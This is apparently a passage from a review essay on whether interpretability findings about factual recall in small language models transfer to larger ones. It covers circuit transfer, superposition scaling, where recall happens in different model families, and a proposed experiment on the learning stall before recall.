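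For specific facts, evidence from Gemma 3 contradicts Upadhyay and colleagues' further claim that small analogs contain the core knowledge of their larger counterparts. The 1-billion-parameter version is 3.7 percent of the size of the 27-billion-parameter version, which is within the range they propose for an analog. Yet in Calderon and colleagues' tests, it failed to encode most of the Wikipedia facts, while the larger version encoded most of them. Researchers might be able to use an analog to study how a large model recalls facts, but they can't use it to determine which facts the large model has stored. Upadhyay and colleagues concede that some behaviours may appear only in the largest models and that research on transfer is at an early stage.

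Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested transfer of mechanisms more directly in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*. They worked with circuits, the sets of attention heads and feed-forward layers that matter most for a task. They scored the importance of each part of a small model, then trained a matrix to convert these scores into predictions for a larger model. To check a predicted circuit, they kept its parts as they were and gave all other parts the values from an altered prompt. They measured how much of the model's performance survived, averaged over circuits of different sizes.

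These are the scores for a multiple-choice task, where an untrained matrix scores 0.25 to 0.28:

| Small model → larger model | Circuit predicted from the small model | Circuit found directly in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 → 3 billion | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3, 1 → 8 billion | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| Llama 3, 3 → 8 billion | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 → 1.5 billion | 0.30 | 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 → 3 billion | 0.37 | 1.13 |
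| Qwen2.5, 1.5 → 3 billion | 0.33 | 1.13 |

The predicted circuits did about equally well in all three Llama pairs, so the scores may not support Shao and colleagues' conclusion that transfer works best between Llama models of similar size. The 1-to-3-billion pair looks best mainly because the direct method did poorly in the 3-billion-parameter model. In Qwen2.5, the predicted circuits were only slightly better than the untrained matrix.

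The test set for this task had only 50 questions, and the table gives the best of several training settings. Training the matrix also requires experiments on the larger model, so the method does not predict a large model's circuit from a small model alone. None of the six tasks in the study tests recall of a single stored fact.

A small model can also lack a regularity that larger ones have. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, approximated the layers of GPT-2 with a linear model that tracks only 32 numbers. They used it to predict how strongly a vector added at each layer would shift the output on tasks such as detecting irony. The average rank correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.77 in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.995 in GPT-2 Large, which has about six times as many parameters. Someone who tested only the smallest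 model would have underestimated how well the approximation works in GPT-2 Large.

### A toy prediction tested on released models

Superposition is one of the few cases where researchers derived a number from a toy model and then looked for it in large models. Elhage and colleagues introduced the toy models in 2022, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes their design. The network receives a list of features, most of which are zero in any one example. It compresses the list into a shorter one and then has to reconstruct the original.

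In the simplest case, it must store two features, f₁ and f₂, in one number:

h = f₁ − f₂

The network reads the first feature back as h and the second as −h, replacing negative values with zero. If f₁ is 1 and f₂ is 0, then h is 1 and the network correctly returns 1 and 0. If both are 1, then h is 0 and the network incorrectly returns 0 for both. The two features can therefore share a dimension as long as they rarely occur together. A linear readout can't do this, because it leaves at least half of each feature's variation unexplained.

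In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used a version of this model to study how loss depends on width. Their networks had to store 10,240 features, some much more common than others, in vectors of 8 to 1,024 numbers. The researchers made superposition weak or strong by adjusting the weight decay. With weak superposition, the network stored only the most common features, so the loss depended on how common the others were. With strong superposition, every feature had its own direction, and the loss came from overlaps between these directions.

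Geometry limits how small these overlaps can be. For n vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, the average squared overlap is at least

(n − m) / (m × (n − 1))

which is close to 1/m when n is much larger than m. Since the interference adds to the loss in proportion to the squared overlap, the loss should also fall as 1/m. In the toy model it did, for three different patterns of feature frequency, although very uneven frequencies made it fall faster.

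Liu and colleagues then examined the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, with models from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its unembedding vector as the feature's direction. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, as predicted. After they subtracted a constant for each family and text collection, the loss fell as

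1 / m^0.91

with a standard error of 0.04 on the exponent, close to the predicted value of 1.

The overlap result is a weak test of the theory, because a network that had learned the best possible arrangement would score almost the same as one with random directions. With 50,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, the smallest possible average squared overlap is 0.00098, while random vectors average 0.00100. The lengths of the vectors are more informative. With weak superposition, most tokens would have vectors close to zero, and the released models did not show this pattern.

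The match in loss is less likely to be chance, but it has other possible explanations. Wider models in these families are usually deeper too, so width alone may not cause the improvement. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the losses from limited width and limited depth may shrink at similar rates. They also cite a different toy model, without superposition, that predicts the same 1/m rule, though mainly for networks with excess capacity.

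For recall, the main gap is that the test measured only the unembedding and not, as Shi and colleagues point out, the inner layers, where a model would look up Conti's birthplace. Overlap between the vectors for "Florence" and "Rome" differs from interference between facts about Conti and Mozart. Smith and colleagues fill this gap in their formula for scholarly references by assuming three power laws, which link model size to usable dimensions, publications to mentions, and mentions to signal strength. Their data can test these assumptions only together.

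### Recall in different places

The three-step account of recall by Geva and colleagues comes from two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Choe and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* They used 100 facts that each model recalled correctly and ran three tests at the last token of the subject:

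1. They used causal tracing, restoring the output of one part of the network at a time.
2. They restored a whole vector but kept one part's noisy output, to see how much of the recovery depended on that part.
3. They blocked one type of layer across five consecutive layers and counted how many of the model's top 50 words still related to the subject.

In GPT-2 XL and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, all three tests pointed to early feed-forward layers. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the first and third tests pointed to early attention layers, but in the second, keeping the noisy output of the most important attention layer reduced the recovery by only 8 percent, compared with 84 percent for the most important feed-forward layer. Choe and colleagues think the second test underestimates attention because information can take another route around the affected layer. It's also possible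 that Qwen2.5 relies heavily on both types of layer, which fits the results for the rest of the family.

The pattern can also differ within a family. Blocking early feed-forward layers did the most damage in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, while the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 depended more on early attention. These models come from different releases, so size may not be the cause. The length of names, the width of the feed-forward layers, the number and type of attention heads, and the vocabulary were also tested as explanations, but none accounted for the differences.

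In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) tested recall of facts with one-token answers in three sizes each of Pythia and Qwen2.5. The study switched off attention heads, starting with the most important, until a model had lost 80 percent of its accuracy. On facts that every size of Pythia knew, this took 135 heads at 160 million parameters, 50 at 1.4 billion and 93 at 6.9 billion. These were 94, 13 and 9 percent of each model's heads, so recall depended on a smaller share of the heads in larger models. For Qwen2.5, the results list a single head at all three sizes, although another passage gives eight for the smallest model.

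Venkatesh attributes the contrast to Qwen2.5's grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their calculations. Switching off a shared part disables six or seven heads at once, which would make recall look more concentrated than in Pythia. But the Llama models that Choe and colleagues tested also use this design, and most of them showed the GPT-2 pattern. Qwen2.5 and Pythia also differ in training data, and Venkatesh gave them differently worded prompts.

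It's also unclear whether the critical head in Qwen2.5 is specific to factual recall. In the two larger models, it was in the first layer, as was the most important head for a different task, working out which of two people in a sentence received an object. A part that the model needs to process any text would appear important in both tests. A better control would measure whether the model can still write grammatical sentences when that head is off. The study did not switch off feed-forward layers, so it can't show where the facts are stored.

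These studies suggest that feed-forward storage and retrieval by attention are a reasonable starting hypothesis for a new model, but that we can't safely assume which layers are involved. Behaviour may not carry over either, since the link between word frequency and stored answers disappeared in two of the Qwen3 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested.

### An example: the stall before recall

Much can be missing even when several small-model experiments agree, as the stall before recall shows. Zucchet and colleagues observed the stall in models trained on biographies, and Nichani and colleagues proved that a simplified model does something similar. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports a third case. During the stall, its models had learned what the words of each template predict but had barely begun to learn about the people,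 so they tended to give similar answers for different people when the template was the same.

All three studies use data in which a few templates or relations recur far more often than any one person. In Nichani and colleagues' proof, this imbalance causes the stall. The agreement among the studies is good evidence that such data produce a stall, but it isn't independent evidence about ordinary text, where conditions may differ. Some names are very common in ordinary text, and uneven frequencies shortened the stall in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments. Attending to names also helps a model make other predictions, such as when a text will mention the same person again, so the model may have developed the attention it needs before it encounters most facts.

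| Claim about the stall | Evidence from small models | Evidence from large models |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: the loss stays at the baseline before recall begins | Found in models with 44 to 400 million parameters | None for stored facts |
| Scaling law: the stall lengthens almost in proportion to the number of people | Holds from 4,000 to 256,000 people | None |
| Mechanism: recall has to wait for attention to names | Borrowed attention removes the stall | Trained models need attention to the subject, but this does not show what delayed their learning |
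| Threshold: the stall ends after a certain number of steps | Depends on the population and how often each person appears | No reason to expect the same number |

Most of the experiments on large models start too late in training to fill these gaps. The earliest OLMo checkpoint that Chang and colleagues used had already been trained on 170 billion tokens. Hakimi and colleagues saw OLMo improve gradually before its answers became correct, but this could happen with or without an earlier stall.

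The closest parallel involves facts given in the prompt rather than stored facts. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) tested checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. After 17 billion tokens, the model picked the right one of four items in the prompt 24.9 percent of the time, which is about chance. But its internal vectors already contained some of the structure that the finished model uses to find the right item. Useful structure can therefore form in a large model before its accuracy improves, as it did in the small models during their stall.

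*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracks a dip in performance early in training across Pythia models of different sizes. The models had to complete a sentence with the name that had appeared only once, and for a while they did worse than chance. This dip came at step 2,000 in the models with 160 and 410 million parameters and at step 1,000 in the one with 1 billion. In a second 160-million-parameter model, trained separately with more frequent checkpoints, it came at step 2,850. Two runs of the same size thus differed almost as much as runs of different sizes, so a study of the dip would need several runs at each size.

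No one seems to have tested for the stall itself in a large model. Existing checkpoints may be too far apart to show a short stall, which could begin and end between two of them. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) sampled models with up to 13 billion parameters about every 20 billion tokens, while the attention heads in Trott's study appeared after 2 billion.

The missing experiment is to train models of perhaps 400 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the same web text, saving checkpoints often during the first few billion tokens. The text would include invented biographies from the start, and runs would differ in the number of people but not in the number of exposures per person. At each checkpoint, researchers would compare the loss on a person's birthplace with the loss after swapping in another person's name, and equal losses would mean that the model is not yet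 using the name.

The claim about behaviour would fail if the large model did not stall between learning which cities are common and starting to use names. The scaling law would fail if the stall occurred but did not lengthen with the number of people. To test the mechanism, researchers would repeat Zucchet and colleagues' attention patching in the large model. If the model still stalled for just as long when given attention patterns taken from after the stall, the stall would have a different cause in large models.
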